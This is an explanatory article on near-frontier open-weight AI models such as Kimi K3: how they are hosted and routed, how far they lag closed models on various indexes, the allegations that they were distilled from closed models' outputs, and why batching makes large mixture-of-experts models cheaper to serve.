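# Near-frontier open-weight AI models on shared hosting services

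## What are open-weight models, and what does it mean to host one?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained weights anyone can download. The weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts until the model produces useful output. Anyone who has the weights, a program to do the arithmetic and a large enough computer can run the model without asking its developer. The weights of a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, stay with the developer and its chosen partners, and everyone else sends text to a service and gets text back.

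Most people use the largest open-weight models as a service too. The files can be downloaded, but running the models takes data-centre hardware, so companies called hosts run copies on their own machines and sell access. The host usually had no part in making the model. For example, NVIDIA offers the Chinese model Kimi K3 as a trial service and states on the model's page that it neither owns nor developed the model.

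Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, shows how large these models can be. Its model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters. At four bits (half a byte) each, they would fill 1.4 terabytes, and the published files total 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that for each small piece of text it uses only some of its sub-networks ("experts"), in this case 16 of the 896 at each stage of the calculation. About 104 billion parameters are in use at any moment, but the rest must stay available because the next piece of text may need different experts.

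### One request to Kimi K3

Suppose a small company has built a coding assistant on K3. A programmer types a question about a failing test. The company's application adds the relevant files and some standing instructions, then sends the bundle over the internet with the model's name and a key that identifies the company's account. Suppose the bundle comes to 20,000 tokens. A token is the unit of text that a model reads and writes, often part of a word. Exame's *Kimi K3.1 Pro chega com foco em programação e API mais barata* (2026) explains that Moonshot charges for both input and output tokens. Other hosts do the same. The company doesn't hold the model's weights, and so far only it can read what the programmer wrote.

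Here the application sends the request to a router, a service that passes each request to one of several hosts, though it could also send the request straight to a host. OpenRouter, a large router, works with more than 60 hosts and handles 100 trillion tokens a month. Its *Kimi K3* page listed 19 hosts serving K3 through it in late November 2026.

OpenRouter chooses among hosts by comparing what a good reply would cost at each one, how fast the host is, how often it fails or turns requests away, and whether its tool calls (the structured commands by which a model operates other software) are well formed. It then picks a host at random, heavily favouring those near the top. If that host fails, OpenRouter picks again from the others. Later messages in the same conversation go to the same host for as long as it keeps the earlier text in a cache, so that it doesn't have to process that text again.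 Customers can also name the hosts they will accept, or rule some out.

The router has no copy of the weights either, but it receives the text. Sacra's *OpenRouter Data Driven Routing Moat* describes OpenRouter as being in the middle of the full request path and charging the customer directly.

The host has already loaded a copy of the weights into the memory of its accelerators (GPUs or similar chips), and it uses the same copy to serve other customers. The host's software splits the text into tokens and runs them through the weights to get a set of probabilities for the next token. It picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete. Running a trained model to produce output in this way is called inference. K3 writes out its reasoning before its answer.

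Inference does not change the weights. The programmer's code can become part of a model only if someone keeps the text and later trains on it. Some hosts keep text, and OpenRouter's default setting allows hosts that store it and may train on it. A customer who objects has to change the setting.

The reply goes back through the router to the application. When the programmer writes again, the application normally resends the whole conversation, because the model has no memory between requests. According to K3's model card, the model's earlier reasoning should be included too. A host that handles only the tenth message of a conversation therefore also receives the nine before it.

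The application's maker, the router and the host have now all handled the programmer's text. Moonshot has not seen it unless it is the host. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) lists the company's own price for K3 as $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. At that price, 20,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens cost 7.5 cents, which the application's maker pays to the router and the router passes on to the host. Other hosts set their own prices, and by late November prices on OpenRouter ranged from $9.50 to $22.50 per million output tokens of K3. Moonshot earns money from another host's sales only if the two have a contract that provides for it. Its licence requires the larger hosts to reach an agreement with it.

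Developer, host, router and customer are roles, and one company can fill several of them or share one with another company. Moonshot is both developer and host for anyone who uses its own service. On Foundry, Microsoft's platform for AI models, two companies divide the host's job. TechNode's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reaches enterprise users through Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry* (2026) reported that K3 arrived there through the specialist host Fireworks AI within three days of the release of its weights. For its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, Fireworks provides the machinery for inference and Microsoft handles deployment and governance, according to Microsoft (2026). That route costs $2.05 per million tokens in and $10.35 out. Five days earlier, Microsoft (2026) had listed the same model in its own catalogue at $2.30 and $11.50. Customers have to check the particular offer to learn which companies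 will handle their text, because the model's name doesn't identify them.

### Open-weight and open-source

The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, does not consider models like K3 open-source, though people often call them that. Its definition of open-source AI requires the weights, the code, and enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* argues that weights alone do not give people what they need to use, study, share and modify an AI system.

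By that standard, there is hardly any open-source AI near the frontier, the capability level of the best models available. In a September 2026 report, Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, counted 16 notable open releases, none of which came with the required data recipe, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla campaigns for open models, so it had no motive to understate how many qualified.

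K3 is typical. Moonshot published the weights, a technical report and parts of its infrastructure, including a communication library and tools for running AI agents at scale, but The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) does not list training data among the released materials. Outsiders can therefore run K3, test it and train it further, but they cannot rebuild it or check what it was trained on. In September 2026, three US agencies alleged that Moonshot had trained K3 on outputs extracted from Claude Fable 5, an allegation that Mozilla's report called "asserted, and unshown". Published training data would have given outsiders much more to check the allegation against than the weights do.

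Sources define "open" differently, which makes counts of open models hard to compare. RedMonk (2026), an analyst firm, calls a model "fully open" if it has an approved open-source licence such as Apache or MIT, whether or not its training data is public. Half of the ten most-used models in Mozilla's report have such a licence, but the Open Source Initiative points out that this does not mean they meet its definition of open source. Willison observed that Moonshot consistently uses "open weight" in its own materials. That term means only that the model's files are available to download.

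### Five ways to run a model

A customer who has settled on an open-weight model still has to decide where it will run.

| Way of running the model | Who operates the machine | Who chooses the model version | How one pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own service | The developer | The developer | By the token, or by subscription |
| Shared endpoint | A host | The host; the customer picks from its catalogue | By the token |
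| Dedicated endpoint | A host, with hardware reserved for one customer | The customer, within what the host supports | By the hour, idle time included |
| Rented GPUs | The customer, on a rental company's hardware | The customer | By the hour, or for a fixed term |
| Owned hardware | The customer | The customer | The purchase price, then power, space and staff |

An endpoint is a network address to which an application sends requests. At a shared endpoint, one running copy of the model serves many customers, and each pays for the tokens it uses. A dedicated endpoint reserves the hardware for one customer. Akamai, a cloud company that is introducing both, recommends shared endpoints for irregular traffic and dedicated ones for steady, heavy use, because it will charge for every minute a dedicated endpoint exists, including idle time.

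A dedicated endpoint and a set of rented GPUs can use the same chips in the same building. With a dedicated endpoint, the host installs the model, keeps the software running and replaces what breaks, while a customer who rents bare GPUs does all of that themselves. Renting GPUs and owning them both count as self-hosting, because the customer runs the model with their own software.

Self-hosters know which version of a model they are running because they loaded the files themselves. Control over the version matters, since a host can serve the same published weights with fewer bits per number. This technique, called quantisation, saves memory and time but may reduce quality. OpenRouter lets customers filter hosts by number format, from 4 bits to 32, but by default it may send a request to any of them.

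Moving between the five is fairly easy on the software side, because most hosts and the common self-hosting programs accept requests in the format OpenAI introduced for its own models. Akamai tells customers that most applications can switch by changing the address, key and model name. Some hosts lack features that an application needs, though. On OpenRouter, 17 of the 19 hosts of K3 accepted tool calls, and a coding assistant is of little use without them. Someone with the hardware can start their own server with a single command, but K3 needs a lot of hardware, with Moonshot recommending 64 or more accelerators.

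### Why publication is final and a service is not

If Moonshot deleted K3 from Hugging Face, the site where it published the files, copies that people had already downloaded would still work, because each is complete and runs without contacting Moonshot. Some copies are public, including one that the Hugging Face user MIgion9 offers under their own account in *Kimi K3*, with the commands for starting a server from it. Moonshot has grounds to sue anyone who breaks the licence's terms, but it cannot switch off their copy. Governments face the same difficulty. On 16 October 2026, China began to require registration for exports of certain AI technologies, including open-weight models, but the rule did not apply to weights already published, including K3's, according to Inc. Russia.

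A hosted service can stop at any moment. On 18 November 2026, Fireworks AI's status page *Service Outage for Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reported a full outage of the company's shared endpoint for that model. The cause was a fault, but a host could deliberately drop a model or cut off one customer just as quickly. That decision would affect only the host's own machines, and customers could switch to another host that has a copy of the model. By contrast, the developer of a closed model can end access for everyone it serves, because no outsider has the weights.

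Publishing a model's weights is final only for the version published. Moonshot was free to withhold the next version's weights, and briefly did. It sold access to K3.1 Pro through its own service while the model was "not yet open weights" (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Having a copy of a model also doesn't guarantee being able to run it. Mozilla's report, as relayed by Tom's Hardware, describes K3 as open but not runnable by most people who hold it. A host's decision to stop serving the model can matter a good deal to those people, even though they have the files.

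### From Llama 2 to Kimi K3.1 Pro

Meta's Llama 2, released in 2023, was the first open model to approach the frontier, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. *How far behind are open models?*, which draws on 17 benchmarks, finds that the gap between open and closed models was smallest at about that time. OpenAI, by then known for closed models, published the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 but at first sold it only as a service, so developers could not yet inspect, modify or run it themselves, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Moonshot released the weights on 27 July, and seven hosts were offering the model through OpenRouter the same day. Moonshot also sold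 Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own service first, from 23 October, and released the weights on 4 November, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. On 3 December Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the best closed models on public sale.

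## How far behind the frontier are the best open-weight models?

Estimates from 2026 put the best open-weight models six weeks to ten months behind the public frontier. Broad capability indexes mostly show a gap of three to six months. Private tests, whose questions developers haven't seen, tend to show a larger gap.

### How to calculate a lag

An open-weight model's lag is the time between its release and the release of the first closed model on public sale that scored at least as high. The score comes from either one benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) or an index that combines several.

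Raschka based the 93-day figure on the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* describes the index as an estimate of general capability based on item response theory, a method from educational and psychological testing. The method estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty together, so it can compare students who took different tests. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, uses a version in which a model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)), so a model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. Most AI benchmarks become too easy within years or even months, according to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). A common scale is useful because old and new models have therefore often not been tested on the same benchmarks.

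Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level on 1 September, 64 days before Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November. No better open-weight model had come out by 3 December, so the lag had grown from 64 days to 93.

Amazon's Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model, scored 323. Claude Fable 5 had reached that level 175 days before Ergo's release on 1 December, and 177 days before Raschka's calculation. Ergo's score is 14 points below K3.1 Pro's, but its lag is almost twice as long. A few points can add months because the frontier moves in steps, and a model that falls just short of one closed release is compared with an earlier one.

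The lag also depends on the starting date. Counting from 23 October, when K3.1 Pro first went on sale as a service, would cut its lag at release to 52 days. Raschka counts from the publication of the weights throughout, and the resulting lags show no steady trend: 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3.

All of these lags measure how much earlier a closed model reached the same score as an open-weight one. The 93-day lag therefore doesn't predict when an open-weight model will match Claude Fable 5.2, which was the best closed model on 3 December, with a score of 368. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) forecast that Chinese models would need about 9 to 11 months to match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given to selected users in April, although K3's backward lag on the same scale was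 only about five months.

### Why estimates for the same model differ

K3 was about a month and a half behind in scaling01's comparison using the Intelligence Index, another Artificial Analysis product, and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI. The Intelligence Index gives 58% of its weight to short coding problems and agentic tasks (those a model carries out in many steps with tools), and K3 is good at both. Epoch instead uses the results to estimate how hard each benchmark is and how well it separates models. K3 did poorly on a hard one, FrontierMath, where it trailed a seven-month-old closed model. The K3 figure on Epoch's scale is scaling01's own preliminary calculation, based on fewer tests than Epoch would normally want.

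The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculates that the model was 3.4 months behind the frontier on the Intelligence Index. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found it similar to GPT-5.2, which was then six months old.

Even with one index, the answer depends on what counts as catching up. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and looked for the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. It refitted its index many times on resampled results and counted the open-weight model as caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the refits. This lenient rule gave an average lag of four months. When Epoch required the open-weight model's estimated score to be strictly higher, the average rose to six months. The choice of rule matters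 because the scores are uncertain. Epoch estimated Kimi K2.6's score at 151.6 points, for example, with a range from 148.4 to 159.3.

Mozilla estimated the gap from the length of tasks that models can complete. METR, a research non-profit, measures this as the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. Mozilla fitted curves to METR's results and found that closed models could handle tasks of 8 to 12 hours and that open-weight models were about 4.4 months behind, Tom's Hardware reported. Mozilla also estimated that the closed models' task length doubles every 5.5 months. Together, the two figures imply that closed models can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as open-weight models can at any given time. Mozilla's estimate is close to Epoch's four months but further from the six months that Epoch's stricter rule gives.

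CAISI's estimates of the gap are among the longest. It chose its benchmarks, some of them unpublished, before seeing the results, and in April 2026 it found DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), estimates four to seven months for the same DeepSeek model and GLM-5.2, but it covers only hacking skills, and AISI warns against applying the estimate to anything else.

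| Source | Open-weight model and date | Measure | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026 | Progress Index | 93 days (64 at release) |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | Intelligence Index | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | Epoch Capabilities Index | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| Tom's Hardware, on Mozilla | Leading models, data to September 2026 | METR task lengths | 4.4 months |
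| yaroslavvb | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Intelligence Index | 3.4 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | CAISI's own set of tests | About 6 months |
| Epoch AI | Best available each day, January to May 2026 | Epoch Capabilities Index | 4 months (6 by the stricter rule) |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | CAISI's own set of tests | About 8 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking tests only | 4 to 7 months |

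Some widely quoted figures measure the gap in score rather than time. In July 2026, Mozilla announced that the gap between open and closed models had narrowed to 3%. This kind of figure depends on how the index spaces its points. Artificial Analysis put K3 three points behind the best closed model in July. K3 was nine points behind by mid-September, after a new closed model had gone on sale and the index had adopted a new set of tests.

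### Public tests and private ones

The study of 17 benchmarks that dated the smallest gap to early 2025 found that open-weight models lagged closed ones by 8 to 10 months on the eight private benchmarks and by 4 to 6 months on the nine public ones. The researchers divided each benchmark's scale into steps, usually of five percentage points, and measured the time between the first closed model and the first open-weight model to cross each step. The lag changed over time in much the same way in both groups.

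How far DeepSeek V4 Pro appears to lag behind closed models depends on the tests used. It looked level with closed models about two months old on the tests DeepSeek chose to report, but on CAISI's tests it performed like GPT-5, which was about eight months old. The closed model GPT-5.5 beat it by 6 percentage points on GPQA-Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, but by 34 points on PortBench, an unpublished test of rewriting programs in a different programming language, and by 33 on a largely private test of abstract reasoning.

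One explanation is that developers train their models on tasks that closely resemble those in public benchmarks, which raises scores more than general ability. Epoch AI thinks open-weight developers plausibly do this more than closed ones, so it warns that its four-month estimate of the gap may be too low. On its own selection of benchmarks, SemiAnalysis found that K3 may score higher than Claude Fable 5, but its staff still preferred Fable for daily work, which they attributed partly to Anthropic's better tools for using the model.

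Tuning probably doesn't account for the whole difference, because public and private tests also differ in what they measure. Many public tests have become too easy to separate strong models. On CAISI's three mathematics benchmarks, V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 both scored at least 96%. But on CAISI's hacking benchmark, which is public, V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by 39 points, more than on either private test. Long, difficult tasks seem to expose a gap whether or not the questions are private.

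Open-weight models can also do well on unfamiliar tests. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which introduces a family of open models, includes a new test of how many issues a model can find. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 found 51.5% of the issues and Claude Fable 5.1 found 51.9%. But OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found 77.4%, and it found more distinct issues alone than six open-weight models did together.

The private figures may overstate the lag. Closed developers had some access to two of the supposedly private benchmarks in the 17-benchmark study, which would favor their models. People who run private tests also often send them to outside hosts that promise not to keep the questions, and a host's copy of an open model may perform worse than the original.

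CAISI ran the models itself, so faulty outside hosts can't explain the lags it found, which were about eight months for V4 Pro and six for GLM-5.2. For V4 Pro, it used DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond. It also downloaded GLM-5.2 and reproduced two of Z.ai's scores. Reproducing a score on short questions doesn't rule out faults that appear only in long tasks, though. Small choices in setup also affect scores. On mathematics, CAISI's scores were 5 to 10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai supplied.

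### Training on closed models' outputs

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. It might explain why the lag is as short as it is. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI allege that Moonshot trained K3 on outputs from Claude Fable 5. They accuse six Chinese developers of extracting billions of tokens from US models since late 2024, and call distillation the core of these companies' strategy.

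Moonshot has denied that K3's gains came from distillation and credits changes to the model's architecture, according to VOA, the US international broadcaster. Anthropic and OpenAI say they have disrupted extraction attempts that they link to Moonshot or people associated with it. Their statements are evidence of extraction attempts, but they don't show how much the resulting data improved K3.

Fable 5 went on sale 37 days before Moonshot announced K3. That was almost certainly too late for it to contribute to K3's pretraining, the long first stage that gives a model its basic abilities, but not too late for post-training, which refines how the model performs particular tasks. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that blocking distillation would hurt Chinese developers soonest in post-training.

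The agencies say that DeepSeek extracted data between late 2024 and mid-2025, but their list of source models includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. The list may combine several periods, but the mismatch is still a reason for caution about the details.

In *On Kimi K3*, the commentator thezvi judged that distillation clearly accounted for some of K3's gains, but nowhere near all of them. K3 is much larger than earlier open-weight models, which explains many of its gains, and its preliminary score on Epoch's index was in line with the existing trend for Chinese models. scaling01 noticed that Chinese developers' Intelligence Index scores had risen faster than American ones since about autumn 2025, as one might expect if distillation had increased. But catching up is also easier than leading, since others have already shown what works, and scaling01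 did not regard the pattern as strong evidence of increased distillation.

Distillation has probably shortened the lag, but public evidence doesn't establish by how much. The abilities an open-weight model gains this way are just as real to its users, but a lag shortened by distillation is more fragile, because a developer that relies on a rival's outputs can lose access to them.

### Stronger closed models and smaller open ones

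These lags are measured against closed models on sale, but developers have stronger models before they sell them. Anthropic's staff had Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, while the public could not buy a model of similar strength until Fable 5 went on sale on 9 June. scaling01 puts Mythos Preview at 161 and Fable 5 at 160 on Epoch's scale. If Mythos Preview would also have matched Ergo's score on the Progress Index, Ergo was 280 days behind Anthropic's internal frontier at release, compared with 175 days behind the public one.

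Delays between training and release are not new. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release, according to SemiAnalysis. Such delays mean that a frontier developer can shorten the measured lag by holding a model back.

A lag of three months is available mainly to people who use a host or can afford a cluster, because open-weight models that run on less hardware are further behind. According to Tom's Hardware, a chart in Mozilla's September report showed the best open-weight model that fits on one server scoring 10 points below the top, and the best that fits on a single GPU scoring 23 below. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 estimate by Epoch that models small enough for consumer GPUs match the frontier within a year.

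### What "competitive with the frontier" can mean

The day after Moonshot announced K3, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) based its headline claim on rankings from Arena, a site that evaluates AI models. Arena ranked K3 above Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding, building the part of a website that users see. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* cites Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who also wrote that China had caught up.

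K3 was at the frontier in that kind of coding, but that doesn't mean it was at the frontier overall. It beat Fable 5 on only 12 of the 35 benchmarks for which Moonshot published results. According to scaling01, the 35 included no tests of hacking or of very long documents, and little serious mathematics.

K3.1 Pro is just as uneven. In Moonshot's own results, reproduced in IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, it scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, compared with 57.9% for Fable 5.1 and 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5. On HLE-Diamond, a test of expert knowledge and reasoning, it scored 39.4%, while the three closed models in the comparison scored between 55% and 66%. Agent Arena, which ranks models by how well they serve real users in long tasks, placed it first among open-weight models and 13th overall.

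A claim that an open-weight model is competitive needs to specify the task, the date and the closed model used for comparison. As of early December 2026, K3.1 Pro seems about as capable overall as the best closed model on sale at the beginning of September. It matches newer closed models at some coding and office work but falls well short of them on harder reasoning.

### Whether the lag will grow or shrink

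Sources disagree about whether the gap has narrowed or grown. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that it had narrowed since January 2025, but the 17-benchmark study found that it had grown since then. Epoch's average gap was three months for the period from 2023 to October 2025 and four months for early 2026.

SemiAnalysis argues that the lag is shrinking. It divides the history of language models into three eras and finds that open-weight models take roughly half as long in each era as in the one before to match the era's first major closed model. They took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's o1-preview, which began the reasoning era, and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which began the current era of agents. But closed developers had released newer models by then, so these figures don't measure the lag behind the newest closed model.

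Extrapolating such trends has already failed at least once. In mid-2026 the hosting company Doubleword drew a line through past lags on the Intelligence Index and found that it reached zero around 3 December 2026 (*Prediction*, 2026). On that day Raschka measured a lag of 93 days, though on a different index. Extrapolating from Mozilla's figures would repeat the mistake. Mozilla estimates that task length doubles every 3.9 months for open-weight models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If those rates held, open-weight models would be ahead within about 11 months. By contrast, scaling01 found that the trend lines on Epoch's index never cross.

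Recent news suggests the lag will grow. VOA reported that Z.ai's next flagship, GLM-5.5, has missed its November 2026 due date, and that one source told Reuters new US limits on overseas computing power could delay it into the first quarter of 2027 or beyond. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations said its major releases, now about six months apart, could come more than a year apart if the company lost all access to computing power abroad. If no open-weight model surpassed K3.1 Pro for a year after its release, its lag would reach 14 months even if closed models stopped improving.

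If progress stalled in China, Amazon could still keep improving its open-weight model, Ergo. Chinese companies may also adapt. Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group told VOA that 2027 will be critical in showing whether Chinese chips can sustain long training runs. Chan expects the gap to widen in the near term, but thinks the move to domestic chips could eventually leave Chinese developers less exposed to foreign restrictions.

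## Why is a very large model cheaper to run for many users at once?

A server has to hold all of Kimi K3's weights whether it serves one person or fifty, and it has to read many of them again for every token it writes. A host that runs many requests through the model together spreads the expense of the memory and the reads across its customers. The saving grows with the number of users until the server runs out of memory for their conversations or each reply becomes too slow.

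### Fitting the weights into memory

K3 stores most of its parameters as four-bit numbers, and each group of 32 shares an eight-bit scaling factor, which brings the average to 4.25 bits per parameter. At that average, all 2.8 trillion parameters would take up about 1.49 terabytes. The published files are slightly larger, at 1.56 terabytes, because Moonshot left some parts of the model at higher precision. According to SemiAnalysis, these include the attention layers, which relate each token to earlier ones, and two shared experts per layer that process every token.

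Moonshot's architecture figures account for the difference. The model card lists 93 layers (successive stages of the calculation), of which 92 have experts. Each of these 92 layers has 896 selectable experts, and each expert consists of three grids of 3,584 by 3,072 numbers, or about 33 million parameters, for a total of 2.72 trillion. Each token uses 16 selectable experts per layer, which add up to about 49 billion parameters across the model. Moonshot's technical report gives the total used per token as 104 billion, which leaves about 55 billion for the parts that every token uses. At 4.25 bits per parameter, the selectable experts take up 1.45 terabytes, and at 16 bits, the other parts take up 0.11 terabytes. The sum matches the size of the published files.

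GPUs usually come in servers of eight, and only recent ones have enough memory for K3.

| Eight GPUs of this type | Memory each | Memory in total | Left after loading K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H200 | 141 GB | 1,128 GB | Does not fit |
| NVIDIA B200 | 192 GB | 1,536 GB | Does not fit (24 GB short) |
| NVIDIA B300 or GB300, AMD MI355X | 288 GB | 2,304 GB | 744 GB |

vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the developers of a widely used open-source program for serving models, warns that K3 "can barely fit" on eight B300s and needs at least 16 B200s. NVIDIA has published recipes that use 16 GB200s or 32 H200s for a single copy. Eight GB300s are enough to start the model, but vLLM's setup guide recommends several servers for real production traffic, because conversations need memory too.

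### The memory each conversation needs

When the model processes a token, its attention layers compute sets of numbers called keys and values, which they use again when processing later tokens. The server stores these in the KV cache so it doesn't have to reprocess the whole conversation for every new token. All users share the same weights, but each conversation needs its own cache.

Moonshot designed K3 to keep this cache small. Only 24 of its 93 layers store keys and values for every token. The other 69 keep a fixed-size summary, which each new token overwrites. When the model is split across eight GPUs, the cache on each GPU takes up about 27 kilobytes per token plus 54 megabytes per conversation, according to LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026). A million-token conversation takes up about 27 gigabytes per GPU. SGLang, the serving program, would need about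 105 gigabytes per GPU if all 93 layers stored keys and values in the same compressed form. Without that compression, the figure would be more than 40 times higher, or over four terabytes, well above the size of the model.

Eight B300s have 744 gigabytes left, or 93 gigabytes per GPU. In the simplest arrangement, all eight GPUs store the same keys and values, so the extra GPUs add no room for more tokens. SemiAnalysis found that a B300 server had space for 3.25 million tokens. Its benchmark replays recordings of its own coding sessions with Anthropic's Claude Code, in which the median request has 142,000 tokens of input. About 23 requests of that length would fill the space. But throughput stopped rising beyond eight simultaneous sessions, and the server began to discard text it would soon need again. The limit may have come so early because some sessions run much longer than the median and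 saved copies of the fixed-size summaries also take up room.

Smaller weights leave more room for conversations. vLLM (2026) compared 8-bit and 4-bit versions of an older model, DeepSeek-V3.2, on the same requests. With 8-bit weights, the cache was often full and requests had to queue. With 4-bit weights, the requests took up only about a quarter of the cache. This gives hosts a strong financial reason to quantise, whatever the effect on quality. vLLM can also shrink the cache itself for K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, by storing it in 8-bit or 4-bit form.

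### Reading the prompt and writing the reply

Inference has two phases. In the first, called prefill, the GPUs process the prompt's tokens in large groups. When the coding assistant sends 20,000 tokens, the GPUs can read a weight from memory once and use it for thousands of tokens, so the speed of prefill is limited by how fast the GPUs can do arithmetic.

In the second phase, called decode, the model writes its reply one token at a time, because each token depends on the one before. For each token, the GPUs read the weights again but do very little arithmetic with each weight, so memory speed usually limits how fast decode runs.

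K3 uses about 137 gigabytes of weights for each token, with 26 for the 16 experts chosen in each layer and 111 for the parts that every token uses. A GB300 can read about 8 terabytes a second, so eight of them need at least 2 milliseconds per token, which limits them to about 470 tokens a second. vLLM measured 111 tokens a second on eight GB300s with a single user, and LMSYS reached about 113.

Both results fall far short of the limit set by memory speed because other delays matter more with one user. LMSYS started at 44 tokens a second and found that most of the time went to launching hundreds of tiny operations and waiting for the GPUs to exchange results. It more than doubled the speed by merging operations and making the exchanges faster. A lone user therefore leaves most of the server's memory speed unused, and even more of its capacity for arithmetic.

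Hosts serve many users at once by batching their requests. The server computes the next step of many replies together, reading each weight once and applying it to every token in the batch that uses it. Up to a point, another user adds little to the time each step takes.

Speculative decoding uses the same spare capacity to speed up output for a single user. A small model guesses the next few tokens, and K3 checks all the guesses in one step and keeps those that pass, so reading the weights once can produce several tokens. vLLM used this to raise the speed for one user from 111 to 331 tokens a second. The gain depends on how predictable the text is. vLLM reports about 4.7 accepted tokens per step for coding and 2.6 for creative writing.

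The technique helps less as the batch grows, because checking the guesses takes up processing time that other users' tokens need. On a chat workload, K3 rejected about five of every eight tokens checked in a typical step. At a batch size of 256, LMSYS raised throughput by 68% by checking only guesses that were likely enough to pass. At batch sizes of eight or fewer, skipping the unlikely guesses brought no benefit, since checking them took almost no extra time.

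### How many experts a batch uses

Batching is more complicated for a mixture-of-experts model, because two users' tokens may need different experts. The saving depends on how often their tokens use the same experts.

Suppose that each token chooses 16 of a layer's 896 experts evenly and independently of the others. The chance that one token leaves a particular expert unused is 1 − 16/896, or about 98.2%. The chance that all B tokens in a batch leave it unused is that number to the power B. The expected number of experts that the GPUs must read in each layer is therefore:

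896 × (1 − (1 − 16/896)^B)

The table shows this divided by the number of tokens. The last column also includes the parts that every token uses, assuming the GPUs read each weight once per step.

| Tokens in the batch | Experts read in each layer | Expert reads per token | Weights read per token, whole model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 16 | 137 GB |
| 8 | 120 | 15 | 38 GB |
| 64 | 613 | 9.6 | 17 GB |
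| 256 | 887 | 3.5 | 6 GB |
| 4,096 | 896 | 0.22 | 0.4 GB |

In a batch of eight tokens, the tokens mostly use different experts, so almost all of the saving comes from the parts of the model that every token uses. With 256 tokens, nearly every expert is already in use, so more users add almost no weights to read. A mixture-of-experts model therefore needs much larger batches to get the full benefit of sharing than a model that uses all its weights for every token, which gets that benefit from the second user onwards.

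In practice, some experts are used more often than others, and tokens from similar text tend to use the same ones. Both effects increase the overlap, so the GPUs read fewer distinct experts than the formula predicts. But uneven use also gives some GPUs more work than others. Every GPU has to wait for the slowest one before the next layer can start, and *UltraEP* (Wei, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports that spreading experts over more GPUs makes this problem worse.

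Moonshot trained K3 to spread work evenly across its experts. In a batch of 4,096 tokens, an equal share would be about 73 tokens per expert. SemiAnalysis explains that the training method calculates how far each expert is from its share and adjusts the scores that decide which experts the next batch will use. This balances the load over the training data, but a host whose customers mostly write code may still see some experts used far more often than others. Hosts can compensate by rearranging the experts, but Wei and colleagues note that existing tools do this periodically, based on past load, so they can handle a sudden change in traffic badly. Moonshot has published a library, MoonEP, that gives every GPU a predictable amount of work regardless of which experts are used, according to Open Source For You's *Moonshot AI Open Sources MoonEP Parallelism Library*.

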